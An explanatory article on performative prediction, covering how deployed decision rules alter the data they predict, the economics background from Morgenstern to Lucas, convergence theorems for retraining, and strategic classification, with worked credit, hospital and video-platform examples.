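# Whether learned decision rules keep predicting once decisions are based on them

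## How using a prediction can change what it predicts

A fitted decision rule is a formula or model, estimated from past data, whose output decides or helps decide who gets what. To build a credit score, for example, analysts find which borrower traits went with repayment in a bank's old loans and use that pattern to score each new applicant. The bank then lends to people above some cutoff. Hospitals pick patients for extra care in much the same way, and welfare offices pick households for aid. A rule is deployed when real decisions start to depend on its output.

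Before deployment, analysts usually test the rule on past cases that they kept out of the fitting. If it predicts those well, they expect it to predict next year's cases well too, but that only follows if next year's cases come from the same process as the old ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on the problem, point out that the standard formulation of machine learning assumes this process stays the same whatever model anyone deploys. But the bank made its old loans before the score existed. Any change in features, outcomes or recorded data that deployment causes is a performative effect, while change that would have happened anyway, from a recession or a new virus, is ordinary drift. Both can reduce accuracy, and the drop alone does not show which is at work.

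Performative effects can also make predictions more accurate. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and puts it at the top of the page, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. By contrast, when a navigation service reports that a road is clear, the prediction is self-negating because drivers take that road and congest it.

### Four routes

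The most direct way a prediction can change what it predicts is through the help it is used to allocate. In an example from *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), a model predicts heart disease from a patient's age and smoking history, the prediction influences treatment, and treatment changes the chance of illness but not the smoking history. Help can also change the features that a later model will use. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) mentions a Mexican social-services system whose interventions changed the household profiles it later scored, and an HIV clinic where outreach to patients at risk of dropping out became part of the histories used for the next model.

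The people being scored may also change their behaviour, through either gaming or improvement. Gaming changes the measured feature but not the outcome it stands for, while improvement changes both. Suppose a bank scores applicants on whether they have savings. Of 100 applicants with savings, 95 repay; of 100 without, 80 do. Applicants learn of the rule, and 50 of those without savings, who are as likely to repay as the rest of that group, borrow a relative's money for the week of the application. The bank now sees 150 applicants with apparent savings, of whom 135 repay, so the repayment rate in that group falls from 95% to 90%. If those 50 people had built up savings of their own, and if savings were what enabled borrowers to repay, the rate would have stayed at 95%.

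Staff also respond to predictions. A caseworker who reads "high risk" on a file may visit more often, write down more of what she finds, or give up on the family sooner, regardless of what the office formally grants. Some designers want such a response. De Unánue and Sobrino, for example, describe scores for police officers' risk of an adverse event that are meant to change how supervisors and officers behave. In medicine, predictions can lead doctors to do less. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) note in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that doctors have prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer whose stated purpose is to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook.

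Even if nobody behaves differently, the decision determines which outcomes are recorded. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. If it lends strictly by a score cutoff, its records remain sound for applicants above the cutoff, but it has no repayment records for those below. If loan officers make exceptions, for example for an applicant who came across well in person, the few low scorers who get loans are better risks than low scorers in general, and a model refitted on their records will rate low scorers too highly.

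These routes change the data in different ways. In the improvement version of the savings example, more applicants have savings, but the link between savings and repayment holds, so the old formula still gives each applicant the right number. Gaming also changes applicants' features, but it weakens the link as well. The heart treatment changes only the link between features and outcome. Perdomo's mathematics covers this last case, while Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's framework allows both the features and the link to change. An analyst who only compares the features of this year's people with last year's would flag the improvement as a problem and miss the effect of the treatment.

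### A worked example

Suppose a hospital's old records, from years when it had no treatment, show that 30% of one group of patients suffered a complication. A new treatment halves the risk. The hospital fits a rule to the old records and treats anyone whose predicted risk is 20% or more. Each year it retrains the rule, refitting it on the data collected under the previous version and deploying it again.

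| Round | Predicted risk | Decision | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | treat | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | do not treat | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | treat | 15% |

In the first round, the treatment lowered the risk from 30% to 15%, sparing 15 patients in every 100 the complication. An auditor would therefore find that the rule had overstated the risk by a factor of two. The harm comes from refitting the rule to these outcomes, because the refitted rule correctly describes patients who had the treatment, and the hospital takes the low figure as a reason to withdraw it. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know the risk without treatment, which is still 30%, but the newest records no longer contain it.

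The example also shows that treatment can affect two kinds of accuracy differently. Calibration means that a predicted 30% comes true 30% of the time. Ranking (statisticians often call it discrimination) means that higher scores go to cases with higher true risk. If the hospital has a second group of patients with a 10% risk and leaves them untreated, then in the first round calibration fails for the treated group, but the ranking stays correct because the treated group's 15% risk is still higher than 10%. If the second group's risk is 18% instead, the ranking is reversed because the treated patients have the higher score but now the lower risk, even though the treatment helped them just as much as in the first case.

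Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what each kind of accuracy can show about whether using a model helps or harms patients. In their simple setting, one yes-or-no feature divides the patients, and a hospital that previously treated either everybody or nobody now treats only the group at high risk of a harmful outcome. If the hospital previously treated nobody, a drop in how well the model ranks patients by risk after deployment suggests benefit, and a rise suggests harm. The reverse is true if it previously treated everybody.

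Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a rule calibrated both before and after deployment has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect. Calibration beforehand means that the prediction equals each group's old risk, and calibration afterwards means that the same prediction equals the new risk, so the two risks are equal and deployment did not change the outcome. They leave richer features and mixed earlier practice to further work, so their list of cases cannot be used as it stands to audit a real hospital. It is enough to show, however, that high accuracy after deployment should not be treated as evidence of success.

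### Can a published forecast come true?

Economists met the same problem in their own forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in a 1928 book that people react to a sufficiently authoritative economic forecast in ways that make it wrong. He compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes's flight from Moriarty. If Holmes plans to take the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off early, but Moriarty can work that out too, and the reasoning never ends. Morgenstern thought only social events had this problem, since the weather does not respond to its forecast. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, in which a prediction makes itself come true, and named it the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, a rumour that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail.

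A formal reply came in 1954, from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who wrote about prices, and from Herbert Simon, who wrote about election polls. Call the published forecast *p* and the outcome that follows its publication *R*(*p*), and let both lie between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if *R*(*p*) = *p*. Now look at the difference *R*(*p*) − *p*. At *p* = 0 it cannot be negative, and at *p* = 1 it cannot be positive. If *R* is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the difference must pass through zero somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. (With several quantities at once the proof needs a theorem from topology, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.)

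Suppose that each extra point in a published poll lowers a candidate's vote share by a fifth of a point, because some of her supporters stay at home. If the poll gives her a share *p*, she gets *R*(*p*) = 0.66 − 0.2*p* on election day. If a pollster publishes 66%, she will get about 53%. A forecast of 55% will be correct, because publishing it leads to a result of 55%.

The proof shows that such a forecast exists but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that the forecaster would have to know the whole function *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. Later work narrowed the result. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even for well-behaved economies, unless the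 forecaster works from a very narrow class of data. Some philosophers rejected the argument outright, and *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) is one example. One objection was that Simon was not justified in treating the variables as continuous.

In the hospital example, the outcome does not change continuously with the prediction. It jumps from 30% for predictions below 20% to 15% for predictions of 20% or more, so no prediction comes true. Whether a correct prediction exists depends on where the cutoff is. If the cutoff were 10%, a prediction of 15% would lead to treatment and come true. If it were 35%, a prediction of 30% would lead to no treatment and also come true. Only a cutoff above 15% and no higher than 30% leaves the hospital without a correct prediction.

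If the share of patients treated rises gradually with the prediction instead of jumping at a cutoff, some prediction is again guaranteed to come true. For example, if doctors treated nobody at a predicted 10%, everybody at 30%, and a steadily rising share in between, a prediction of about 21% would come true, with 57% of the group treated.

Perdomo offers another solution, which keeps the jump and randomises the prediction. He proves that a forecaster can always find randomised predictions that pass a chosen set of calibration checks, however abruptly outcomes respond, as long as outcomes stay within fixed bounds and the checks are suitably smooth. In the hospital example, the forecaster would score a random third of the patients just under 20% and the rest at 20%. The first group goes untreated and has a risk of 30%, while the others are treated and have a risk of 15%, so the average is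 20%, as predicted. But the prediction is wrong within each group, and a third of the patients miss a useful treatment by chance.

### Goodhart and Lucas

In a 1975 paper on monetary management, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law does not explain why this happens. Gaming is one possible cause, but the hospital's rule failed without it.

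Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), supplied a mechanism for large models of the economy. His argument, now known as the Lucas critique, runs as follows:

1. The equations of such a model summarise people's decision rules, and each person's rule is the best one for the situation he or she faces.
2. The best rule changes when the prices, incomes or taxes that a person has to forecast begin to behave differently.
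3. A change of policy makes them behave differently.
4. So a change of policy changes the equations.

Lucas states the third step earlier in the paper but omits it from the one-sentence summary at the end. The argument depends on this step, because a policy that didn't affect anything people try to forecast wouldn't change the equations.

His best-known illustration is the Phillips curve, the observed link between higher inflation and higher output or employment. In his version, suppliers see their own price rise and cannot tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are going up. They produce more only when inflation exceeds what they expected:

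output = trend + *k* × (inflation − expected inflation)

While average inflation holds steady, expected inflation is constant, and a statistician will find that each extra point of inflation goes with *k* more output. If a government acts on this finding by permanently raising inflation, expected inflation rises by the same amount. The two terms cancel, so output stays on trend. The statistician described the past correctly, but the relationship held only under the old policy.

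Lucas thought his conclusion was fundamental for comparing policies but "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. Forecasters of his day often refitted their equations and adjusted them when recent errors ran in one direction, much as a bank retrains a credit model, and he granted that their short-term forecasts were good. A bank that retrains every month may likewise predict repayment accurately without knowing what would happen if it halved its cutoff.

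Economists disagree about how often the critique matters in practice, and *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reviews the dispute. Lindé argued in 2001 that the usual test cannot detect the effect in small samples. Rudebusch found in 2005 that the critique had modest importance for models of monetary policy, and doubted that weak statistical tests explained the finding. Estrella and Fuhrer reported in 2003 that some models with forward-looking households and firms, which should have met Lucas's objection, may be less stable than older backward-looking ones. On the other side, McLeay and Tenreyro argued in 2020 that the measured Phillips curve flattened because central banks had changed the way they set policy. None of this refutes the critique's logic. The economists disagree about how much people respond, which the logic alone cannot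 determine.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Calling a deployed rule "stable" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the rule stays as accurate in use as it was on past data. It can mean that retraining returns the same rule, which is known as performative stability. Whether repeated retraining reaches such a rule depends partly on how strongly the data respond to the rule in use. "Stable" can also mean that the decisions stay good for the people they affect.

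Suppose a hospital treats patients whose predicted risk is above 10%. Its model first predicts a risk of 30% for a group of patients, but treatment lowers their actual risk to 15%. After retraining, the model predicts 15%, which is still above the cutoff, so the hospital keeps treating these patients. The prediction is now accurate, and further retraining doesn't change it. The hospital was right to treat these patients from the start, even though its first prediction was twice their actual risk.

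Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a performatively stable rule to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never give a reason to change it. A stable rule can still predict poorly. Perdomo constructs a case in which a rule is performatively stable and perfectly calibrated on the data it produces, yet explains none of the variation in outcomes. Other rules would have predicted far better once deployed.

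Worse, a rule can do harm while staying accurate, and retraining can fail to correct it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients needless radiotherapy. It predicts six-month survival from the speed of tumour growth and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, and the model ranks patients at least as well as before. If the centre refits the model on the new records, it predicts even shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the centre continues to withhold their treatment.

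## Theory: when retraining settles down

The hospital in the worked example switched its treatment on and off forever with a cutoff of 20%, but settled after one round of retraining with a cutoff of 10%. A theory of retraining should explain the difference. Most such theory uses the definitions in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field. The later survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner has the same main title.

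### Stable rules and optimal rules

The parameters θ are the numbers that specify a rule, such as the weights in a credit score. The distribution map gives the data *D*(θ) that would result from deploying the rule with parameters θ. In the basic version, the data depend only on the current rule, so deploying the same rule in two different years produces the same data.

The performative risk of a rule is its average error on *D*(θ), the data that its own deployment produces. The analyst chooses how to measure error, for example by the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Two definitions follow:

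- A rule θ is performatively stable if no other rule has a lower average error on *D*(θ).
- A rule is performatively optimal if no other rule has a lower performative risk. Here each competitor faces the data that it would itself produce.

As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, an analyst can check stability with the data at hand by refitting the rule and seeing whether the new fit does better. Optimality is harder to check because it depends on the data that undeployed rules would produce.

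Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the score it receives. A video platform is easier to picture. Suppose half the visitors subscribe to a channel and half do not. Without any predictions, 70% of subscribers and 30% of the others would watch the channel's new clip. The platform shows the clip more prominently to visitors with a high predicted chance of watching and hides it from the rest. For every 10 points by which a prediction lies above 50%, 2 more visitors in 100 watch, and below 50% the effect runs the other way. A rule is then a single number θ, the distance of its predictions from 50%. For subscribers:

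predicted share = 0.5 + θ

actual share = 0.5 + μ + εθ, with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2

For everyone else, the signs after 0.5 are reversed. The old records give θ = 0.20, which predicts that 70% will watch. Once the platform deploys this rule, 74% of subscribers watch, so retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25, where the platform predicts 75% and 75% watch. In general, the stable rule is μ/(1 − ε), whereas the optimal rule is μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.333 here.

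| Rule | θ | Predicted share of subscribers | Actual share | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to old records | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal rule overstates the subscribers' share by almost 7 points and still has the lowest error. Squared error is the squared gap between the predicted and actual share, plus the variation among individuals, which is greatest when half of them watch and shrinks as the split becomes more one-sided. The rule's exaggerated predictions lead the platform to push the clip harder at subscribers and hide it more thoroughly from the others. Both groups then become easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

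Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this mechanism steering and separate it from learning, which means predicting better on the data as they are. On the data that the stable rule produces, the optimal rule's error is 0.0069 higher than the stable rule's. Deploying the optimal rule changes the data, which lowers its error by 0.0111, so the whole improvement comes from steering. The same happens when predictions are self-negating. With ε = −0.2, the stable rule predicts 66.7% and the optimal rule 64.3%, because a lower prediction does less to pull subscribers' behaviour back towards 50%.

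Finding the optimal rule is difficult as well as ethically awkward. Performative risk can have several low points even when the error measure is well behaved, and an analyst has to deploy a rule to learn what data it produces. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses a method that deploys two slightly different rules, for instance one on each half of the population, and moves towards the one with the lower error. A platform that used this method would be experimenting with how to make its visitors predictable, even if it only meant to improve accuracy.

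### The convergence theorem

Retraining aims at stability, and Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable rule, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β

The three constants have the following meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the rule. If two rules lie a distance *d* apart, the data they produce lie at most ε*d* apart. The distance between two data sets is the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one set into the other (the "earth mover's distance").
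- γ measures the strong convexity of the error, meaning how sharply the error curves upwards around the best fit. If γ is large, the data pin the best rule down firmly. If it is zero, a tiny change in the data can move the best rule a long way.
- β measures smoothness. When a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the error changes by at most β.

If a rule makes the same prediction for everyone and the analyst uses squared error, γ and β are equal and the condition becomes ε < 1, which means that when the rule changes, the data must shift by less than the rule did.

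The proof compares what happens to two rules when each goes through one round of retraining:

1. Take any two rules θ and φ. Retraining on *D*(θ) gives a new rule *G*(θ), and retraining on *D*(φ) gives *G*(φ). Let *d* be the distance between the new rules.
2. On *D*(φ), the best fit is *G*(φ), so the slope of the average error there is zero.
3. On *D*(θ), the best fit is *G*(θ), which lies a distance *d* away. By strong convexity, the slope at *G*(φ) is then at least γ*d*.
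4. So replacing *D*(φ) by *D*(θ) changes the slope at *G*(φ) by at least γ*d*.
5. But the two data sets differ by at most ε times the distance between θ and φ, and smoothness limits the resulting change of slope to β times that.
6. Therefore γ*d* is at most εβ times the distance between θ and φ, and *d* is at most εβ/γ times that distance.

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two rules by at most εβ/γ. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that retraining leaves exactly one rule unchanged. The distance from any other rule to this stable rule shrinks by at least the same factor each round, which is called linear convergence. On the video platform the factor is 0.2, and the distance falls from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance about a thousandfold, while with 0.95 the same reduction takes 135 rounds.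 The 1954 argument about published forecasts proved only that a correct forecast exists, but Banach's theorem also shows that repeated retraining converges to the stable rule.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the stable and optimal rules are at most 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* limits how fast the error changes as the data change. So when people respond weakly, retraining ends up close to the optimal rule, and steering can add little.

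Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is dropped. Without strong convexity, it can fail however weakly people respond. Suppose the error is the outcome times θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is εθ. If the current θ is positive, the outcome is positive, and retraining sets θ to −1. The outcome then becomes negative, so the next retraining sets θ to 1. The rule jumps between −1 and 1 forever, although θ = 0 is stable. Perdomo and colleagues construct a similar case without smoothness, in which a kink in the error function makes the rule alternate between 2 and −1/(2ε).

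If sensitivity is too high, retraining can make the predictions diverge. Suppose a rule that predicts θ is retrained to minimize squared error, and the outcome is 1 + εθ, where ε is the sensitivity. With ε = 1, each round adds 1 to the prediction and no stable rule exists. With ε = 1.2, starting from 0, the predictions are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and so on without limit.

Cutoffs cause a different problem. A slight change in the rule may make the data jump, and then no finite ε describes the response. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where students' chance of graduating jumps at the score below which they receive help. The hospital example with the 20% cutoff failed for this reason, but all the patients in that group had the same score. If scores are spread out, a small change in the rule moves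 only the few people near the cutoff to the other side, so the data as a whole may still change gradually.

The theorem is awkward to use because analysts seldom know ε and can't choose it, although they can choose γ and β through the error measure and any penalty they add to it. Retraining may still settle for a particular population when ε exceeds the limit. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation, a gradual form of retraining settled at sensitivities above the limit they had proved for it.

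### Small samples, slow responses and outside change

So far each round has used the full distribution *D*(θ), but a real bank sees a finite number of loans. Perdomo and colleagues show that with enough data in each round, retraining gets within any chosen distance of the stable rule and stays there, provided ε is below half the earlier limit. But the sample size their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of measured variables. With ten variables, halving the chosen distance multiplies the required sample size by about a thousand. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a bank may well need far fewer loans.

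Analysts also have to decide how often to redeploy. They could deploy a new version after every observation, or keep improving the rule privately and release it less often. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed in 2020 that both approaches converge under the same condition on ε, and that waiting takes fewer deployments but more data. If the number of observations per deployment grows with the square of the round number, then by their formula, cutting the squared distance to the stable rule to a hundredth takes about 1,000 times as many observations and 10 times as many deployments. Redeploying after each observation takes about 100 times as many of both. Frequent redeployment works particularly well when people respond weakly to the rule. When they respond more strongly, waiting reaches the stable rule sooner, because each version comes closer to the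 best fit for the current data before its release changes those data.

People may also take time to respond. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) studied populations whose current data depend on earlier deployments as well as the latest one. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, retraining still converges to a stable rule under a generalised form of the sensitivity condition. "Stable" here means stable on the data that appear once the population has finished responding.

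Suppose that visitors to the video platform respond with a delay, moving only halfway in each round towards the behaviour they would eventually settle into. Retraining then gives 0.20, 0.22, 0.232 and 0.239, approaching the same stable value of 0.25 more slowly. In the first round, the share of subscribers who watch rises by 2 percentage points instead of 4, so an analyst who measured the response then would estimate the sensitivity at half its true value.

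Gradual reactions can even help retraining settle down when predictions are self-negating. Suppose that each extra minute of delay forecast for a road eventually leads enough drivers to avoid it that the actual delay falls by a minute and a half. If the drivers all react at once, each refitted forecast misses by more than the last. If they move only halfway toward their full response in each round, each miss is a quarter the size of the one before. With a self-fulfilling effect of the same strength, gradual reactions slow the growth of the misses but don't stop it.

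In real data, performative effects mix with ordinary drift. Lee and Zrnic treat the data in each round as a blend in which a share *w* comes from a source that ignores the rule and may change over time. The rule influences only the remaining 1 − *w*, so the condition relaxes to

ε < γ/((1 − *w*)β)

If half the data come from an outside source that the rule doesn't affect, retraining can settle down at twice the sensitivity. But when that source changes, the stable rule changes too, and each retraining uses data from the previous round. Lee and Zrnic prove that the retrained rule's total error exceeds the moving stable rule's by at most a constant times the initial distance between the two rules plus the total distance the stable rule moves.

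A simulation based on the records of 30,000 credit-card holders tested this. Some simulated people adjusted their features to improve their scores, and the others ignored the rule. When the data of the people who ignored the rule stayed fixed, retraining did best if that group was large. When their data changed at random each round, retraining did best if the group quickly became small. The simulation measured only how far the retrained rule's error was from the stable rule's error, and the stable rule may itself predict poorly.

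### When the rule's influence is strong

Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that once εβ/γ exceeds the limit of 1, finding a single stable rule belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. If a small change in the rule can shift the data abruptly, a stable rule may not exist at all. Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by keeping all past versions of the rule and choosing one at random for each new case.

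The proof uses regret, which is the total error of a sequence of rules minus the total error of the best single rule in hindsight. With many standard learning methods, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even if the data change in response to each rule. The average regret per round therefore tends to zero. When it reaches zero, no single rule would have done better on the data that the random mixture produced, so the mixture as a whole is stable. The argument holds for any response, including one that jumps at a cutoff. For some common error measures, it also avoids needing a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

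In the hospital example, one such method refits the rule each year to all the records so far instead of only the latest ones. If every year has the same number of patients and the old records count as one year, the predictions are 30%, 22.5%, 20%, 18.75%, 21% and so on, approaching 20%. The hospital treats the group in about two years out of three. A random choice among these versions of the rule is stable and, on average, correctly calibrated, but it leaves a third of the patients untreated by chance, as Perdomo's randomised predictions do for the same hospital.

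The theorem does not identify what the mixture will have learned. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, addresses that question for a more specific kind of response. He assumes that the average outcome has two parts:

average outcome = α*f*\* + β*f*

Here *f* is the deployed prediction and *f*\* is a "stable signal", something that affects the outcome regardless of the rule. On a video platform, *f* could be the predicted watch time of a clip and *f*\* its quality. β now stands for the strength of the feedback rather than smoothness. When β is large, clips get watched mainly because the platform predicted they would be and therefore displayed them prominently.

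Hardt's remedy is a penalty on large predictions. In addition to the squared error, the analyst charges δ times the square of each prediction. If a clip's average outcome is *m*, the prediction that minimises the total is *m*/(1 + δ), so each round of retraining gives

new *f* = (α*f*\* + β*f*)/(1 + δ)

Each round of retraining multiplies the gap between *f* and its resting point by β/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the feedback is.

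Take α = 0.2 and β = 1.5, and measure quality and watch time relative to the average clip, so that either can be negative. Starting from a prediction of zero for every clip, retraining gives:

| Round | No penalty | Penalty δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2*f*\* | 0.1*f*\* |
| 2 | 0.5*f*\* | 0.175*f*\* |
| 3 | 0.95*f*\* | 0.231*f*\* |
| 4 | 1.625*f*\* | 0.273*f*\* |
| Eventually | grows without limit | 0.4*f*\* |

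With the penalty, the predictions settle at 0.4*f*\*, so clips appear in order of quality. Their actual watch times average 0.2*f*\* + 1.5 × 0.4*f*\* = 0.8*f*\*, twice the prediction, so the penalised rule is not calibrated. Such a rule may suit a platform that only needs to decide which clip goes first, but it would not suit a bank that sets interest rates from the predicted chance of default.

Doubling the predictions would not make them accurate, because visitors respond to whatever the platform deploys. Predictions of 0.8*f*\* would produce watch times of 1.4*f*\*. The only rule proportional to quality that correctly predicts the watch times it produces is −0.4*f*\*, which puts the worst clips first. It is stable for the original squared error. If random variation in watch time is the same under every rule, it is also optimal, meaning that no other rule predicts more accurately once deployed.

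Another option for platforms that care only about order is to rescale the whole set of predictions to a fixed overall size after each refit. Hardt proves that the ranking then approaches the order of the stable signal for any strength of self-fulfilling feedback, unless the starting rule is the exact opposite of that signal. Strong feedback slows convergence. With α = 0.2 and β = 1.5, his bound on the remaining error in direction halves about every six rounds.

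### Measuring the feedback from two rounds

An analyst needs a rough estimate of β to choose δ. In Hardt's model, two rounds of retraining are enough to measure β, because each change in the rule equals the previous change times β/(1 + δ). With the penalty in the table, the first round moves the prediction from 0 to 0.1*f*\*, and the second moves it by another 0.075*f*\*. The ratio of these changes is 0.75, and multiplying it by 1 + δ = 2 gives β = 1.5. The analyst can then subtract the feedback to recover the signal, α*f*\* = 0.2*f*\*.

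Hardt observes that an analyst could then stop retraining and switch directly to the stable rule of the original, unpenalised problem. In this example, that rule ranks the clips backwards, so the platform should use the estimate of β but not switch to the rule.

The method also requires that nothing else change between the two rounds. Suppose α rises from 0.2 to 0.24 after the first round, perhaps because visitors have become choosier. The second change in the prediction is then 0.095*f*\* instead of 0.075*f*\*, and the analyst calculates β as 1.9. Hardt acknowledges that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback when the signal or the response varies over time, unless the analyst can restrict how they vary. Retraining is less affected by such variation. As long as the penalty is strong enough to contain the feedback in every round, the influence of the starting rule fades, although the rule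 may keep changing as its environment changes.

Hardt's calculation assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out another difficulty, sampling error. As retraining settles, the changes from one round to the next become small, and chance differences between samples can hide them. Early rounds are therefore the most informative, but people may still be getting used to the rule during those rounds.

### Language models trained on model output

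Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models whose training text comes partly from earlier models, with fresh, high-quality text as the stable signal. If 90% of each new training set comes from the latest model and 10% is fresh, the gap between the model's word probabilities and those of the fresh text shrinks by a tenth every round. If developers instead keep all earlier text and add new text with the same 10% fresh share, the gap shrinks much more slowly, and halving it eventually requires the total number of rounds to grow about a thousandfold. With no fresh text, the model does not change. These results assume that each model reproduces its training distribution perfectly, so they do not rule out the deterioration that some researchers have reported when models train repeatedly on finite samples of generated text.

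### How far the stable-signal result reaches

Hardt's paper proves its results but does not test them on a real platform, so their relevance depends on whether the assumptions fit. The results require a signal that does not depend on the model. If there is none (α = 0), rescaling after each round keeps the original ranking forever, including any bias in it. The penalty also keeps the ranking but shrinks the predictions towards zero. Even when a signal exists, it may not be quality, because it includes everything in the recorded outcome that the rule does not influence. If visitors click on misleading titles wherever the platform puts them, the retrained model will rank those titles highly.

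The ranking result also depends on the feedback being equally strong for every clip. Hardt extends his convergence proof to feedback that differs between cases, but the predictions then need not settle in proportion to the stable components. Suppose one clip has a stable component of 0.2 and feedback of 0.5, while another has 0.1 and 1.5. With δ = 1, their predictions settle at 0.2/1.5 = 0.13 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The second clip ranks higher, despite having half the stable component, because visitors respond more strongly to its placement.

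Another assumption is that the response is affine, meaning that it changes in a straight line with the prediction. Hardt shows that some curved responses give the same result, but only if the analyst chooses an error measure that matches the curve, which requires knowing its shape. A response that jumps at a cutoff fits neither case. In the hospital example, a penalty of δ = 1 halves every refitted prediction. The hospital starts at 30%, treats the group and observes a 15% risk, so the new prediction is 7.5%. It stops treating, the risk returns to 30%, and the next prediction is 15%, still below the cutoff of 20%. The prediction then stays at 15%. The penalty has stopped the oscillation, but the hospital never again treats a group that would benefit.

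Finally, every kind of case must keep appearing in the data. Hardt's condition allows some cases to become much rarer after deployment, but not to disappear. A bank that lends strictly by a cutoff breaks this condition, so retraining can't correct its estimates for the applicants it refuses, however strong the stable signal is.

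## Theory: people who change in order to score better

Whether retraining settles on a stable rule depends on how strongly people respond to a rule, but the theorems don't specify why they respond. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) derives the response from what people stand to gain by changing and the money or effort it takes. Its opening example is school admissions. The number of books in a child's home is a good predictor of success at school, but books are cheap, and parents who knew that a school counted them could fill an attic with unread books.

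Hardt and colleagues describe the situation as a game with the following steps:

1. The designer publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features.
2. Each person finds the cheapest change that would get her accepted. She makes it if acceptance is worth more to her than the change costs, and otherwise stays as she is.
3. The designer applies the rule to the features as they now stand.

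The designer wants the decisions to be right for people's original features, so any change to those features counts as gaming. Economists call this setup a Stackelberg game because the designer commits to a rule first and foresees how people will react. The designer's best choice is the rule that the previous section called performatively optimal.

### Raising the bar

Suppose 1,000 college applicants have test scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, with ten applicants at each point, and those who score 50 or more are qualified. Each $100 of coaching adds one point to an applicant's score but teaches only test technique. A place is worth $1,000 to every applicant, so an applicant will buy up to ten points if that gets her in.

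If the college publishes a cutoff of 50, the 100 applicants who started between 40 and 50 buy coaching and get in. If it publishes 60, only applicants who started with at least 50 can reach it, and the college again admits exactly the qualified ones. But the 100 qualified applicants who started between 50 and 60 have to buy coaching, at an average of $500 each. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) analyses a similar test and notes that the designer can gain only by making it harder, since a lower cutoff would just let in more unqualified people.

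Retraining would not lead the college to the cutoff of 60. Suppose the college later learns who was qualified and refits its cutoff every year, in whole points. When the cutoff is 50, the coached applicants all score exactly 50, so the college raises it to 51 to exclude them. The next year's applicants buy enough coaching to score 51, and the cutoff rises again. It stops at 55, where half the coached group is qualified. On that year's records, a cutoff of 56 would exclude 50 unqualified applicants but also reject 60 qualified ones. The college therefore stays at 55 and admits 50 unqualified applicants a year, although a cutoff of 60 would admit none.

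### When only some people can game

Now suppose that only half the applicants, at every score, have access to coaching.

| Who can get coaching | Cutoff | Unqualified admitted | Qualified rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Everyone | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Half | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| Half | 60 | 0 | 50 |

With half the applicants coached, every cutoff from 50 to 60 results in 50 mistakes. Raising the cutoff within that range only shifts the mistakes onto uncoached applicants who score between 50 and 60. To admit an uncoached applicant with 50 points, the college has to accept a score of 50, which an applicant who would score 40 without coaching can also reach with it.

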